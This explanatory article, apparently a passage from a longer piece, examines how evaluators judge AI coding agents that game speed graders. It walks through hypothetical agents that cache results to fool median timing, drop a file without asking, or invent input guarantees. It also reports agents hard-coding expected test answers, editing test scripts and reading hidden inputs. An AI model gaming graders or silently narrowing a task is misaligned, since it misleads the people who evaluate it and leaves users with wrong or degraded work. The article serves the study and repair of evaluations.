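The third agent exploits the grader's timing method, which runs the program five times on the same list and reports the median. The agent's program saves the distances from the first run and returns them again if the next list is at the same place in memory and a few sampled addresses match. The first run takes 20 seconds and the other four take 0.001, so the reported speedup is 20,000. With a new list for each run, there is no speedup. The program is also wrong, because it returns the old distances if only unsampled addresses change. An answer by Qwen3.8-27B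 did much the same when Budanaz and colleagues deliberately tested with fixed inputs. It scored 5,309 in that test, but only 20 when the inputs changed between runs. That program also contained a real improvement.

A cache that compared the whole list would be correct, and useful to a company that often repeats a calculation. The grader would still have to time the program on new lists to measure the speed of the calculation itself.

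The fourth agent stops writing the file of identical addresses, which cuts the time to 15 seconds. The distances are right for every list, the gain transfers, and every test passes. But the company's staff can no longer use the file to find typing errors. If nobody read the file any more, the company might be glad to lose it, but the agent should still have asked first or kept writing it.

The fifth agent stores the coordinates in FP16, the 16-bit format, and does the arithmetic in single precision as before. The program now takes 13 seconds. Between 1,024 and 2,048, FP16 can hold only whole numbers, so a coordinate may be off by half a metre and the difference between two coordinates by 1 metre. The distance can therefore be off by at most √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 metres. This limit is within the 2 metres the company allows, and it holds for every list in the zone, not just the tested ones.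 The agent should still mention the change, because the error could reach 5.7 metres if the company later expands the zone to 5 kilometres.

If the company had asked for exact distances and only the grader allowed 2 metres, the same program would not have done the task. *SOL-ExecBench* similarly permits lower precision when the input and output formats match and the error stays within a tight tolerance.

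The sixth agent removes the check for missing coordinates that the original runs on every pair of addresses, which cuts the time to 16 seconds. A comment in the code states that the list must have no gaps. Suppose the company's documentation already guarantees this, because the program that loads the addresses rejects incomplete ones. Lists with gaps are then outside the specification, and the removal is fine. For some of its tasks, HPCAgent-Bench likewise declares in advance that the input will always be of a certain kind.

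But if the agent invented the condition, it has narrowed the specification, and a list that used to produce an error message may now produce wrong distances. The agent stated the condition honestly in a comment, but the company never agreed to it. The agent could have avoided the problem by testing each address once at the start, which takes 20,000 tests instead of about 200 million.

### When the answers conflict

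Some tests reject correct programs. One problem in Gabor and colleagues' collection asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For the input 1, any pair (*A*, 1) is valid, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can submit a correct program and fail, or write in the expected answer and pass. OpenAI's Codex wrote in answers for four of the nine faulty problems, compared with one of the 145 sound ones. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may want an agent to correct a wrong test. When an agent doesn't know whether it may edit the tests, the safest course is to submit the correct program, leave the test alone and report the fault.

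Purpose can also conflict with transfer. If the delivery company's contract fixed the list at exactly 20,000 addresses, the company should keep the second agent's program, but a public ranking of agents should not count the gain.

Disclosing a shortcut doesn't make up for failing the other questions. Ghosh's models described their special cases accurately, and the programs were still wrong. But penalising models for shortcuts they admit could teach them to hide the shortcuts, a risk METR described with monitors.

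### Three decisions

One verdict of "gaming" or "not gaming" often combines three separate decisions: whether the score stands, whether the agent is at fault, and whether the specification needs repair. For the six submissions, they come out like this:

| Submission | Does the speedup count? | Is the agent at fault? | What should the company or evaluator change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of locations | Yes | No | Nothing |
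| Branch for 20,000 addresses | No | Yes, the request said any length | Vary the length of the lists |
| Saved distances | No | Yes, the shortcut gives wrong answers and helps only when the same list comes back | Use a new list for each timed run |
| Missing file | Not until the file is back | Yes, unless it asked first | Test the file as well |
| FP16 coordinates | Yes | No, if it disclosed the change | State which number formats are allowed |
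| Removed test | Only if the company guarantees complete lists | Only if it invented the guarantee | Put the guarantee in the task |

The decisions can differ in real cases too. When Gemini edited the test script, its program was correct, so the score could stand. Someone deciding which files to let the agent edit would still want to know about the change. The Qwen agent that tried to read hidden inputs through the timer also kept its score, which was about 1. In Ghosh's experiment the scores were worthless, but the models gave an honest account when asked.

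How much to blame an agent for gaming depends on which of the four grounds for that charge the evaluator has in mind, and usually on what the agent knew. The test can be repaired without settling blame. Budanaz and colleagues replaced the generator that always put the match in the same stretch with one that agents can't read and that adds an earlier match every time. The judge then rejected 35 of the 84 programs already submitted for the task, 33 of them because of the earlier match. In later runs with the new generator, all seven programs were correct, and they were 2.6 to 56 times as fast as the original.

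A clearer prompt can also reduce cheating. In Ghosh's experiment, adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" cut Sonnet 5.5's cheats from 22 of 60 tasks to one. It barely affected ordinary tasks, where the model passed 28 of 30 instead of 29. METR found a much smaller effect when it reworded its prompt to o3, though the models and tasks were different.

Patching a grader to stop exploits can also block legitimate solutions. Zhong and colleagues had one language model attack a grader and a second patch it after each successful attack. A third check made sure that an honest solution still passed. This reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench. For KernelBench, the only honest solution they used was the reference program. It never used a legitimate PyTorch function for compiling code, so nobody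 noticed when a patch blocked that function for everyone.

### One model, three time horizons

How evaluators classify disputed runs can change a model's *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure from METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

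METR (2026) published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task disallowed.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

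The differences are so large because few tasks are long enough to determine where the curve falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves nearly every task shorter than ten hours. On ten longer tasks, it solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. If the cheats count as failures, its success rate on long tasks is 20%, and the curve drops through 50% at around ten hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70%, and the curve stays above 50% across the range of the tasks, so the point where it reaches 50% has to be extrapolated. Leaving out the cheats gives two successes in five tasks, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

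None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure is about right if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do, but too harsh if it cheats because that is quicker. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

Reports about an earlier model, GPT-5.4, suggest that the way disputed runs are classified can also change a ranking. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives the model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours if the disputed runs count as failures and about 13 if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, would rank above GPT-5.4 in the first case and below it in the second. These numbers are less certain than those for GPT-5.6 Sol because they come from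 an AI-generated news article that cites an unnamed observer.

### The cost of rejecting an invention

A stricter evaluator catches more exploits but also rejects more real improvements. Gabor and colleagues' judge raised false alarms on about 1% of legitimate programs and missed about 17% of hacks. Suppose a judge with those error rates evaluates 1,000 submissions, 20 of which are hacks. It catches about 17 hacks and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 legitimate submissions, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

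Those mistakes probably affect unusual programs most often. One program that GPT-5 flagged as a heuristic contained a number that the author had tuned for speed. The program was correct for any value above a certain threshold, so the tuning affected only its speed. Checking against a hardware limit also flags exactly the results that are surprisingly good.

An evaluator's mistake is also less likely to be noticed when it rejects a good program than when it accepts a bad one. Somebody will eventually run an accepted program on new data and may find the fault, but nobody runs a rejected program, so the mistake may never be discovered. After such a rejection, the delivery company would keep waiting 20 seconds for an answer it could have had in a tenth of a second.

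Some safeguards also exclude honest methods. *SOL-ExecBench* bans programs from running several streams of GPU work at once, because agents had used extra streams to hide work from the timer. Its developers accept that this rules out some real optimizations, but think the loss is small for the large kernels they mostly care about.

A flag should therefore lead to a review rather than an automatic rejection. In HPCAgent-Bench, that meant inspecting about one submission in 200. During the review, the evaluator can keep the score out of the ranking, ask the agent to explain how the program became faster, and run it on inputs chosen so that the explanation no longer applies. For the tree of locations, those would include 20,000 addresses in a single tower block, where there are no distant districts to skip. If the distances are still right and only the speedup shrinks, the evaluator has learned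 where the method works well and has no reason to reject it.
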